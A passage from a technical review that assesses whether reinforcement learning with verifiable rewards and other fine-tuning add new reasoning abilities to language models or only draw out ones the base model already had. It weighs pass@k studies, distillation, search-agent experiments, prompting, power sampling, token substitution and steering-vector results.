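For mathematics, Yue and colleagues started with Qwen2.5 base models of 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and a Llama 3.1 model of 8 billion. They compared each with a version that the SimpleRLZoo project had trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH problems. They also tested Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two trained models that do well on AIME. Both models in each pair sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and could write up to 16,384 tokens per answer. They had 128 attempts per problem on most of the six benchmarks and 1,024 on the hardest.

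The trained models led at $k=1$, but the base models overtook them as $k$ grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, the 32-billion-weight base model was about 9% ahead at $k=128$. On AIME 2024, a trained model that was nearly 30% ahead of its base at $k=1$ fell behind at larger $k$.

The curves had similar shapes for programming and for maths problems with diagrams. The starting models in those experiments had already been instruction-tuned or distilled, so the results concern only what the RLVR stage added.

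The base model often leads at large $k$, but not always. In a more controlled experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems with each of six reinforcement learning algorithms: PPO, GRPO, Reinforce++, RLOO, ReMax and DAPO. On 821 test problems, training raised pass@1 from 10.2% to between 23.8% and 28.1%. At $k=256$, the base model scored 69.1% and the trained models scored between 67.0% and 69.7%, with three of the six slightly above the base. On MATH-500, all six finished slightly above the base.

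Longer training made the loss clearer. These are the results for GRPO:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in test reliability came in the first 150 steps, with almost no loss of reach (pass@256). Over the next 300 steps, reliability rose by 3.2 points and reach fell by 4.4.

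The training columns are the strongest part of the case. The base model failed all 256 attempts on about a third of the problems, and after 450 steps of training on the full set, the model solved slightly fewer of the training problems overall. But GRPO gets no training signal when every answer in a group is wrong, and with eight attempts per problem, most of these hard problems would rarely have produced a correct answer. The experiment shows that this recipe doesn't expand the range of problems the model can solve, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning can't do so.

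Yue and colleagues treat the base model's pass@256 as a ceiling on what RLVR can achieve, and every algorithm's pass@1 remained more than 40 points below it. They suggest that language allows so many possible answers that a sample far from what the base model usually writes is almost always wrong, so training pushes the model back towards its usual output. In Go or Atari games, by contrast, a program can start from nothing and find new strategies by trial and error. They limit their conclusion to current methods, and suggest that longer training, better exploration or repeated interaction with an environment might do more.

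### How much of the reasoning was already there

The base models' wins at large $k$ would mean little if they came from luck, but luck doesn't seem to have helped the base model more than the trained model. In the hand check described in the previous section, Yue and colleagues also examined the trained model. They found at least one sound chain of thought for 23 of its 25 rarely solved GSM8K problems, against 24 of 25 for the base model. On the filtered AIME set, they found one for four of six problems, against five of six for the base model.

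Judging a chain is harder than these counts suggest. One AIME problem describes 900 residents who own various items and asks how many own all four. Qwen2.5-7B, without RLVR, reached a negative number of residents, wrote that this was impossible, started again and ended with the correct answer, 73. This is good evidence that a base model can check its work and change its approach. Yue and colleagues present the chain as correct, but its last calculation contains two arithmetic mistakes. The model added the four ownership totals to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then added 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. Its method was right, but it reached the right answer only because the two errors happened to cancel.

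They also compared which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 of 30 problems, and the trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. The programming comparison in the previous section had one apparent gain and four losses. These results rule out a large hidden gain on those benchmarks, but a small one could easily go undetected with so few problems.

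The claim that the trained model's reasoning was already in the base model also relies on perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a model. For an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to problem $x$,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y\mid x)=p(y\mid x)^{-1/T}$$

where $p(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the whole answer. A perplexity of 1 means that the model was certain of every token, and higher values mean that it found the text less predictable. Yue and colleagues took two AIME problems, sampled 16 answers to each from the base model and 16 from the trained model, and measured how predictable the base model found them. The trained model's answers fell in the lower part of the range for the base model's own, so the base model found them at least as predictable as its typical work.

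This result covers only two problems, and averaging over tokens can hide the one token that matters. Suppose a 1,000-token answer depends on a single unusual token, which the base model would produce once in a million attempts. Lowering that token's probability from near certainty to one in a million raises the perplexity of the whole answer by only 1.4%. The result therefore shows that the base model gives the trained model's text a high average probability per token, but not that it would have reached the same solution in any practical number of attempts.

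### Distillation as the contrasting case

Yue and colleagues found a different pattern in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on R1's reasoning. Its pass@k curve stayed well above the base model's at every $k$ they tested. They compared it with Oat-Zero, an RLVR model trained from the same base. They infer that distillation gives the smaller model new reasoning patterns from its teacher, which can take it past its former limit.

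This explanation is plausible, since a teacher can show solutions that the smaller model would hardly ever sample. But the comparison between training methods is unfair because distillation gave the model a very large set of worked solutions, whereas RLVR supplies only problems and a check on the answers. Learning from many long solutions may also have made the distilled model better at using its existing skills. Although it led at every tested $k$, the base model might catch up with more attempts.

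Training on outside examples does not always widen a model's reach either. In a study of search agents discussed below, fine-tuning on a small set of expert demonstrations did not widen it. The amount and variety of the examples probably matter as much as their source.

### Training for longer

In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues report that longer reinforcement learning training on more varied tasks expands what a model can solve. Their model had 1.5 billion weights.

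There is a reasonable argument for this. Many of the models in Yue and colleagues' comparison had trained on GSM8K and MATH, and Qwen2.5-7B could already solve 96.2% of MATH-500 when given 256 attempts at each problem. Training on problems like these does little to encourage new methods. Harder and more varied tasks leave more room for them, and a long run allows time for early progress on easier problems to lead to success on harder ones.

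However, a large gain can mislead. When Wu and colleagues tested the ProRL model on graph colouring, the base model also solved every puzzle once it had enough attempts. A gain in pass@k on any other ProRL task would need a similar check with more samples before it counted as a new ability.

Changing one training setting at a time has helped little. When Yue and colleagues raised the number of training attempts per problem from 8 to 32, pass@128 improved slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one. Adding a weak KL penalty, which ought to keep the trained model close to its base, left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse. They stopped the 32-attempt run after 220 steps, before it had converged, so neither result is strong evidence about training on the scale of ProRL.

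### What a falling curve can hide

Chen and colleagues argue that a fall in pass@256 doesn't show that a model gained nothing, because the score also falls when a model learns to solve some new problems but stops solving a larger number of others. They also explain why we should expect ordinary RLVR to cause such losses.

Their explanation starts with how quickly pass@k reaches its maximum. For a problem with success rate $p$, the benefit of a small increase in $p$ is

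$$\frac{d}{dp}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right]=k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

If one of eight training attempts succeeds, the best simple estimate of $p$ is 1/8. Pass@256 is then $1-(7/8)^{256}$, which falls short of 1 by about $10^{-15}$. More training on the problem can still make the model solve it more reliably, but it can't noticeably improve pass@256 for that problem. It can also concentrate probability on the solutions the model already produces most often, which may make it less likely to solve other problems. Chen and colleagues call such updates overtraining.

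A single success in eight attempts might also be luck on a problem whose true success rate is much lower than one in eight. Allowing for this, the researchers calculate that about 97% of the potential improvement in pass@256 lies in problems with no successes in eight attempts. The calculation treats each problem separately, but the model uses the same weights for all of them, so training on one problem could still help with another.

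They tested the idea by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes (epochs) through about 7,500 MATH problems. The share of problems that the model got right in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16.0% to 64.3%, so by the end it was training mostly on problems it had nearly mastered. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench barely changed, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. This fits the explanation well and agrees with the GRPO results in the table above.

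The evidence that RLVR also enabled the model to solve new problems is weaker. On three held-out benchmarks, the base model had solved none of 265 problems in 256 attempts each. After two epochs of training, the model solved 70 of them at least once. But it solved 43 of those 70 exactly once, and resampling an unchanged model often produces such single successes.

Chen and colleagues address this with an exact test. Suppose training left a problem's success rate unchanged, and that two batches of 256 attempts contain $c$ correct answers in total. The probability that all $c$ fall in the later batch is

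$$\frac{\binom{256}{c}}{\binom{512}{c}}$$

This is 50% for one correct answer and about 3% for five, so they treat five or more as good evidence of a real change. Only 3 of the 70 apparent gains meet that standard.

Even those three could be due to chance. The 3% applies to one problem chosen in advance, but the researchers looked through hundreds. If about 100 problems each had five correct answers in total and training changed nothing, around three would have all five in the later batch.

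Comparing the gains with the losses avoids this difficulty, because chance alone should produce about as many strong gains as strong losses. At the end of training, the model solved 38 of the 265 problems, 3 of them at least five times. It failed all 256 attempts on 152 problems that the base model had solved, including 32 that the base model had solved at least five times. Strong losses far outnumber strong gains, so the losses are clearly real. The model solved one of the 38 problems at least ten times, which would happen by chance in only about one in 1,100 such cases, so at least one problem probably did become easier. That doesn't show a new ability, because the base model could already have had a success rate of up to about 1.2% on that problem.

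Their other evidence is the experiment described earlier, which trained only on problems where all eight answers were wrong and raised pass@256 above the base model's. Eight failures are weak evidence that a model cannot solve a problem. A model with a 5% success rate fails eight times in a row 66% of the time, but would almost certainly solve the problem at least once in 256 attempts. The training set therefore contained many problems that the base model could sometimes solve, so part of the gain may have come from making rare successes more common.

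Chen and colleagues used this analysis to develop a method that gives most weight to problems with few or no successes. The method kept pass@256 within half a point of the base model's on three benchmarks, while plain reinforcement learning lost 8.5 and 9.8 points on the two harder ones. On AIME 2025, it raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, which is three more problems out of 30. All the results come from single training runs of a 7-billion-weight model. They are good evidence that RLVR needn't narrow the range of problems a model can solve, but much weaker evidence that it widens that range.

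### A curriculum with a teacher's solutions

If hard problems give no training signal, someone can supply a few solutions to get the model started. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, did this with five models of 7 or 8 billion weights. Each round of their training had three steps:

1. Give the current model 256 attempts at each training problem, and sort the problems by how many attempts it needs.
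2. Have a teacher model write solutions to between 20 and 43 problems near or beyond the limit of what the model can solve, and fine-tune the model on them.
3. Apply GRPO to a range of problems chosen to be hard while still producing some successes.

After three rounds, average pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500 was 9.8 points above the base models'. Ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Across the five models, there were 538 cases of a base model failing a test problem in all 256 attempts, and the trained models solved 226 of these. Since 350 cases were unsolved at the end, the trained models must also have failed 38 that the base models had solved.

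A gain this large is hard to explain by resampling alone, particularly when ordinary RLVR showed no average gain on the same tests. But each model was given between 60 and 103 teacher-written solutions over the three rounds. These solved training problems, so they didn't reveal the test answers, but they could have taught methods or habits that carried over. Cai and colleagues report no comparison with a model trained on the teacher's solutions without reinforcement learning, so the experiment is evidence for the combined method but can't show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

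The low baseline scores are another problem. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which DeepSeek had already trained on a stronger model's reasoning, scored 0% on AIME 2024 at $k=1$ and only 15.2% on MATH-500. The limit on answer length, which the paper doesn't report, may have been too short for the model's long chains of thought. If so, training could have raised the score by teaching the model to finish sooner. Qwen2.5-7B scored 17.7% on MATH-500 at $k=1$, about half the 34.5% that Yue and colleagues measured for the same base model, although the two studies nearly agreed at $k=256$.

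Some of the figures also conflict. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the reported pass@256 scores imply 53 unsolved problems before training, but the separate count is 86. The trained Qwen2.5-7B has a MATH-500 pass@1 of 63.9% in one table and 46.1% in another. The total of 226 newly solved problems is best treated as approximate.

The paper's clearest sign that training can extend what a model can solve comes from ordinary RLVR, the method its curriculum was meant to improve on. Without teacher solutions, ordinary RLVR raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, a larger gain than the curriculum produced. If the 12.2% is accurate, this contradicts the usual pattern. But the test setup may have held the base model back, in which case much of the gain could come from learning to answer within that setup.

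### Agents that search for information

Mathematics problems usually give the model everything it needs at the start. An agent that uses tools may have to find one piece of information before it knows what to look for next. For example, it has to find out who directed a film before it can look up the director's nationality. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, argue that reinforcement learning might expand the range of such tasks a model can solve, because repeating single searches any number of times can't replace a sequence in which each search builds on the last.

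Their measure, pass@(k,T), is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds when each attempt allows at most $T$ rounds of interaction with the environment. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 200 questions that required a search tool. A second copy learned from expert demonstrations of the same 200 questions. They then gave all three models 64 attempts at each test question, with up to five rounds of search where the task allowed it:

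| 100 test questions of each kind | Starting model solved | RL model solved | RL gained / lost | SFT model solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 84 | 3 / 3 | 89 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 / 1 | 85 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 / 1 | 73 |

Every model had the same tool on the two search tasks, so access to it can't explain the differences, but resampling noise might. The search training didn't include mathematics, yet six mathematics questions changed from solved to unsolved or the reverse, the same number as on each search task. If gains and losses were equally likely, at least five of six changes would be gains 11% of the time. Combining the two search tasks gives ten gains and two losses, which would occur about 2% of the time. There was probably a small improvement, but the result for dependent searches alone doesn't establish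 one.

On the dependent searches, the starting model was slightly better at $k=1$ (36.3% against 33.5%), but the RL model moved ahead as $k$ grew. In mathematics, the curves usually cross the other way. Zhai and colleagues see this reversal as a sign that the agent traded a little reliability for new capabilities.

Greater variety could also produce this pattern. Over 64 attempts per question, the RL model tried an average of 45.5 different search sequences, while the starting model tried 40.1. More variety can lower the success rate of a single attempt while giving the model more chances to find something useful. Sampling the starting model at a higher temperature would test whether it could get the same benefit without training.

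Failing 64 times is also weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, since it is compatible with a success rate of up to about 4.6%. Zhai and colleagues define an expansion of capability as solving a problem that the starting model couldn't solve with any number of attempts, which no finite test can show. They think training reweighted search strategies the model already had, and most of the difference they found was in how it reasoned about the search results. Neither the starting model nor the RL model benefited from searching more than twice, so the RL model hadn't learned to carry out longer sequences of searches.

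The supervised model's loss is better supported. On the dependent searches, the RL model solved nine questions that the supervised model didn't, and the reverse happened only once. The supervised model used far fewer search sequences, averaging 14.7 per question. Zhai and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models learned, because both trained on the same questions. But the RL model trained on about 16,000 of its own attempts and the supervised model on 200 demonstrations, so the amount and variety of training data differed as well.

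### What frontier results can and cannot show

The comparisons in this section cover models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion weights, the largest less than a tenth of the size of Llama 3.1 405B. All three 2026 studies used models with 7 or 8 billion. Developers of frontier systems also spend far more on reinforcement learning, use a wider range of tasks and often train with tools. A larger base model may have more rare successes for training to reinforce, which would make elicitation of existing abilities more likely. It may also have more of the component skills needed to develop new abilities. We can't tell from small models which effect is stronger.

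Frontier systems' improvement at mathematics can't tell us whether fine-tuning gives a model new abilities or changes which existing ones it uses. Their scores reflect the base model, any distillation, reinforcement learning, tools and the amount of computation per answer, and a new release may change all of these at once. Even if reinforcement learning were the only change, a high score from the finished system wouldn't show how often its base model could have solved the same problems.

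A correct proof of a previously unsolved problem would be stronger evidence in that the system couldn't have copied a published solution. But it wouldn't show which stage of training made the proof possible, since the base model might also have produced the same argument once in 100,000 attempts.

Results from frontier models can show what the whole system can do, which matters most to someone assessing misuse. To show what reinforcement learning contributed, a developer would have to publish results for the model from just before that stage, on problems newer than its training data. Outsiders would need the number of successes on each problem, the sampling budget and a second batch of samples from the earlier model.

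For the hardest problems, even the developer might not have enough compute for a decisive test. Showing with 95% confidence that a base model's success rate is below one in a million takes about three million attempts without a single success. At 100,000 tokens per attempt, that is 300 billion tokens for one problem. Testing the base model's next step from correct partial solutions, as described earlier, would take far less compute.

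## Reproducing the fine-tuned behaviour in the base model without training its weights

Repeated sampling can miss an ability that the base model almost never uses. If a better prompt, or another intervention that leaves the weights unchanged, makes the base model match the fine-tuned one, fine-tuning didn't have to build the ability.

Reproducing the behaviour doesn't show that the base model already had the ability if the intervention supplied it. Almost any model will give the right answer if the prompt contains the solution. If the fine-tuned model chooses every token of the base model's answer, the scores will match, but the base model will have contributed nothing. Real interventions supply some of the ability but not all of it, so the evaluator has to work out how much came from outside sources such as worked examples, a search or a second model.

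Failure to reproduce the behaviour in the base model is weak evidence that fine-tuning added a new ability, because a better intervention may exist, perhaps one as simple as the two- or three-word openings that raised a base model's MATH-500 score.

### A prompt with three examples

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) found in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* that a simple prompt could make some base models perform as well as their chat versions. They first compared the two kinds of model token by token. Llama-2-7b-chat answered 1,000 prompts, always taking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same prompt and the chat model's answer so far, and checked where it ranked the chat model's next token. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens it ranked lower were mostly stylistic, such as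 "Thank", "However" and "Remember".

These counts make the two models look more alike than they are, because the base model was continuing text that the chat model had written. At these rates, a 200-token answer would still contain about 45 tokens that weren't the base model's first choice. One of them might be the opening word, which can determine whether the base model answers the question or adds more questions.

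Lin and colleagues then tested the base models directly with a prompt they called URIAL. It contains general instructions and three example answers written in the style of a chat assistant, 1,011 tokens in all, and stays the same for every question. OpenAI models scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. These are the averages:

| Base model | Plain prompt | URIAL prompt | Official fine-tuned version |
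|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7b | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70b | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

The three examples concern renewable energy, a detective questioning a suspect, and a friend who stole money. They can't have supplied the facts for 1,000 other answers, so those facts came from the base model. The prompt supplied much of the style, though. Llama-2-7b scored only 3.18 with examples in a plainer style and no general instructions. Replacing the three examples with different ones in the URIAL style barely changed Mistral-7b's score.

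This is good evidence that the base models already had most of the knowledge that the chat versions use, but it is weaker evidence about reasoning. Lin and colleagues found that open models, including those with the URIAL prompt, were weak at mathematics and coding, and they say fine-tuning may still be necessary for such tasks.

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) reports a less favourable comparison on MT-Bench, another test of chat quality. With URIAL, base models gave competitive first answers, but only Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B matched their official fine-tuned versions. Answers to follow-up questions were much worse, which the paper suggests is because the prompt contains no example of a longer conversation. Adding one might close the gap, so the low scores don't show that the base models can't handle follow-up questions.

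### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, used no examples, no answer checker and no second model. They reasoned that if reinforcement learning mostly makes the base model's probable answers even more probable, a sampling program should be able to do the same. Their target is the power distribution

$$q_\alpha(y\mid x)=\frac{p_0(y\mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'}p_0(y'\mid x)^\alpha}$$

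where $p_0$ is the base model's probability for a whole answer and $\alpha$ is greater than 1. With $\alpha=4$, an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

This is the reweighting formula from earlier, with $\log p_0(y\mid x)$ as the reward and $\beta=1/(\alpha-1)$. The reward depends only on an answer's probability under the base model, so the method improves accuracy only where more probable answers are more often correct.

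Lowering the temperature does something different, because it sharpens the choice of each token separately. The following example is adapted from one by Karan and Du. Suppose an answer can open in two ways. Opening A leads to a single answer with a probability of 44%, while opening B leads to two answers with 28% each. Here is the effect of a temperature of 0.5 compared with $\alpha=2$:

| Sampling method | The answer that opens with A | Each answer that opens with B |
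|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 44% | 28% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 38% | 31% |
| Power distribution, $\alpha=2$ | 55% | 22% |

A low temperature favours B because B is the more probable opening overall, even though A leads to the most probable complete answer. Karan and Du argue that the power distribution suits reasoning because it avoids probable early steps that lead only to improbable continuations.

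No program can add up the probabilities of every possible answer to compute the denominator. Karan and Du therefore use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which only needs to compare two versions at a time. With $\alpha=4$, it works as follows:

1. The base model writes a block of 192 tokens at a temperature of 0.25.
2. The program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
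3. The program replaces the old version $y$ with the new version $y'$ with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\ \left(\frac{p_0(y'\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)}\right)^{4}\frac{g(y\mid y')}{g(y'\mid y)}\right\}$$

4. After ten attempts at rewriting, the model adds another block and the process repeats.

Here $g(y'\mid y)$ is the probability that the rewriting step turns $y$ into $y'$. The second fraction corrects for the rewriting step being more likely to produce some versions than others. With enough attempts, the results would follow the power distribution exactly, but ten per block gives only an approximation.

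Karan and Du compared this with GRPO training on MATH problems. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems, and GPQA consists of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Base model, power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
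| GRPO-trained model | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling recovered 87% of the reinforcement learning gain on MATH-500, but a low temperature alone recovered 67%, so much of what training had added on this test was just less randomness in the choice of tokens. Power sampling beat reinforcement learning by the most on HumanEval with Phi-3.5-mini, where it scored 73.2% and the GRPO model scored 13.4%. That gap reflects the training run more than power sampling, because training had lowered the model's score from 21.3%.

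The search supplied no mathematical knowledge, since the program never saw a correct answer, but it did supply extra computation. For answers averaging 679 tokens, power sampling generated about 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. An evaluator could generate nearly nine ordinary answers with the same number of tokens, but would then need a way to choose between them. The multiplier grows with the length of the answer, so an answer ten times as long would take about 88 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling if the blocks stayed the same size.

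Newer samplers are faster. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports a method that aims at the same distribution, reaches similar accuracy and runs 7 to 40 times faster. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the wasted computation to rewriting from random positions. The power distribution differs from the base model's mainly at a few points where the model is uncertain, so their sampler concentrates its rewriting there.

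Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried power sampling on three other base models and recovered much less of the gain from reinforcement learning, between 18% and 27% on MATH-500. Part of the difference comes from the baseline, which in their study was ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6. If Karan and Du's low-temperature score is used as the baseline for their result, the share recovered falls from 87% to 61%.

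On AIME, Zhang and colleagues found no consistent gain from power sampling. On the 2024 problems, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 10.0% with ordinary sampling and 9.6% with power sampling, while the trained model scored 23.1%. But power sampling worked poorly on long answers. It raised the share of AIME responses that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share with no final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%. Repeated text is easy to predict, so it can be highly probable without being useful. This result shows that sharpening with this sampler can't replace the training, but the base model may still have the ability.

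### Borrowing a few of the fine-tuned model's tokens

A heavier intervention lets the fine-tuned model choose some of the tokens. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team had the base model write each answer while a program compared the two models' probabilities for every next token. Wherever they differed by more than a set amount, the program took a token from the model trained with RLVR. The team also ran the experiment the other way round, putting base-model tokens into the trained model's answers. They used Qwen2.5-32B and two trained versions of it, SimpleRL and DAPO. The results on AIME 2024 were:

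| Tokens inserted | Changed tokens per answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL tokens into base answers | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| Base tokens into SimpleRL answers | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| DAPO tokens into base answers | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| Base tokens into DAPO answers | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

The trained models mostly chose tokens that the base model already ranked highly. At positions where the two models clearly differed, the trained model's top token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. *Sparse but Critical* concludes that RLVR guides the model towards better reasoning that the base model could already reach.

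I think the experiment supports a narrower claim. The base model can evidently continue from a good decision and often has that decision among its options, but this doesn't show that it can choose the right one. Choosing among three options 38 times gives more than $10^{18}$ combinations, and the trained model made each choice after processing the answer so far. If a chess grandmaster chose one move in 25 for a club player, the player's results would greatly improve, but the player would still lack the grandmaster's judgment, even if they had considered every one of those moves.

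Zhang and colleagues go some way towards separating the two models' contributions. In their version, the trained model chooses the token only where the two models' first choices differ, which happened at about 4% of positions, or roughly 250 tokens per answer. They ran several variations on Qwen3-4B-Base with 120 AIME problems:

| Change to the base model's answers | Success per attempt | Share of the training gain |
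|---|---|---|
| No change | 10.0% | 0% |
| Start with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| Start with "Alright", then use the base model's own first choice wherever the models differ | 14.7% | 51% |
| Use the trained model's first choice wherever the models differ | 18.4% | 91% |
| Trained model writes the whole answer | 19.3% | 100% |

The trained model usually opens with "Alright". The word contains no mathematics, so the 35% it recovers is good evidence of elicitation. But the rise from 51% to 91% depended on the trained model's particular choices. The base model's score on these problems varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% across runs, so the 1.5-point difference between the second and third rows could be noise.

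Simple rules couldn't replace the trained model's choices. It often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but making the base model write "Wait" at a fixed kind of position lowered its success rate to 4.5%. In 38 successful answers that Zhang and colleagues examined, about three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording. Because the trained model supplied the replacement tokens, the experiment also relied on whatever that model had learned about choosing words in context.

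### Pushing the base model's internal activity

Steering adds a vector to the base model's activations and leaves the choice of words to the base model. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, used steering to build a hybrid of a base model and a reasoning model. They suspected that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps such as checking a result, backtracking or setting a smaller goal. They built the hybrid in four stages:

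1. They trained a small sparse autoencoder on the reasoning model's activity, averaged over each sentence. It sorted the sentences into between 5 and 15 kinds of reasoning step.
2. They ran the reasoning model's answers through the base model and found the positions where the two models disagreed about the next token.
3. For each kind of step, they trained a vector that, when added to the base model's activations, made the reasoning model's next token more probable. A small extra network learned how strongly to apply it.
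4. To write a new answer, they ran both models together. Where the models disagreed, the autoencoder used the reasoning model's activity to identify the kind of step, and the program added the matching vector to the base model.

Venhoff and colleagues tested nine pairs of models on three sets of maths problems. For the four pairs whose reasoning model was trained with reinforcement learning, the hybrid recovered about 76% of the gap between the base model and the reasoning model, with only about 5–12% of tokens steered. For the four distilled models, it recovered about 11%.

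The average hides large differences between tests. With Qwen2.5-32B and its RL-trained version, the hybrid recovered 94% of the gap on GSM8K but 60% on MATH-500 and 49% on another set of MATH problems. On the harder problems, therefore, reinforcement learning had added a good deal that these vectors couldn't reproduce.

The low figure for distillation fits the idea that a teacher's solutions can teach a model new methods. The fairest comparison is between two reasoning models built from Qwen2.5-32B that both scored above 95% on MATH-500. Steering raised the base model's score by 20.7 points in the hybrid with the RL-trained model, but by only 5.4 points in the hybrid with the distilled one. However, Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their vectors may have been too weak to capture what distillation changed.

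It is harder to tell which model supplied the competence in the successful hybrids. A dozen vectors can't store the solutions to hundreds of problems, so much of that competence must have come from the base model. But the reasoning model processed every partial answer and determined where to steer and which vector to use. Its tokens were also the training targets for the vectors and for the network that set their strength.

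Venhoff and colleagues ran controls on two of the pairs. The full hybrids recovered about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH-500. Choosing the kind of step at random cut this to 20–28%, and replacing the trained vectors with random ones made the base model perform worse than it did without steering. The choice of step and the vectors therefore both matter. But because random vectors contain no competence, we can't tell from these controls whether any of the hybrids' competence came from the trained vectors or the reasoning model.

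Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, avoid having a second model guide each answer. They froze the base model's weights and used reinforcement learning to train the steering vectors themselves. Each vector was the same for every problem and every token. The average scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six maths benchmarks were:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Base model, sampled at temperature 1 | 14.3% |
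| Base model, always taking the most probable token | 24.8% |
| Base model with one trained vector, at the best layer | 40.1% |
| Base model with a trained vector at every layer | 42.9% |
| Full fine-tuning of the weights | 43.8% |

A single vector of a few thousand numbers recovered 87% of the gain over ordinary sampling, or 81% if the gain is measured from the score of 24.8%. I find this the strongest evidence for elicitation among these experiments. A constant vector can't contain a plan for each problem, so almost all the problem-specific computation must have come from the base model's weights. But the vector can change how later layers process the text, so there is some chance that it caused a computation the base model never performs without it.

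Some vectors had very simple effects. The last-layer vector mainly made the model more likely to start its response with "To". Adding "To" to the prompt raised the base model's average by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the gain from that vector.

With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, vectors at every layer again came close to full fine-tuning, scoring 25.8% compared with 26.4%. But the model already scored 21.5% when it always took the most probable token, so there was a much smaller gain to explain.

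### The same intervention on another base model

As a further control to help show where the competence came from, the evaluator can apply the same intervention to a second base model that is weaker or was pre-trained on little relevant material. If this model improves just as much, the intervention probably supplied the competence. If only the original base model improves, its weights probably contributed something the second model lacked.

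Existing results allow a rough version of this control for URIAL. The prompt raised Llama-2-7b's average score by 1.43 points and Llama-2-70b's by 1.41. Since the larger model is much more capable but gained about the same amount, the gain probably came mostly from better presentation, which the prompt supplied.

For the token experiment, the trained 32-billion-weight model could choose tokens for a much smaller Qwen2.5 model. The evaluator would have to limit the larger model to the same 38 tokens per answer, because the two models would disagree more often and the larger one might otherwise write most of the answer. If the small model also reached 25% on AIME, most of the competence must have come from the larger model's tokens.

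The hybrid needs more preparation, because a steering vector must have the same number of dimensions as the model's internal activations. The evaluator would train new vectors in the weaker base model but still use the original reasoning model to determine when to apply them. Venhoff and colleagues tested small models, but they paired each one with a reasoning model of the same size, so their tests don't provide this control.

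In the nearest published experiment, Sinii and colleagues moved trained vectors between related models. They scored each transfer so that 1 means the full gain a model gets from its own vectors and 0 means no gain. Vectors trained on Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.55 in its instruction-tuned version and 0.32 in its mathematics version. Vectors from the mathematics version scored 0.74 in Qwen2.5-7B but made the instruction-tuned model worse, scoring −0.34. These models share much of their training, so a successful transfer could mean either that the vectors themselves supply the competence or that they draw on abilities the models have in common. A failed transfer to an unrelated model would be no more informative, because the same direction might represent something else there. It would be better to train new vectors in the second model with the same data and number of steps, then compare the gains.

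A weak model can also fail this control for reasons other than lacking the mathematical skill, such as being unable to follow the prompt. The evaluator should first confirm that the same kind of intervention works on that model for an easier task. It also helps to use problems that both base models solve about equally often beforehand, so that neither has more room to improve. If neither model improves on those problems, the evaluator still can't tell whether the ability is missing or the intervention was too weak to bring it out.

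## Measuring how much information the training had to supply

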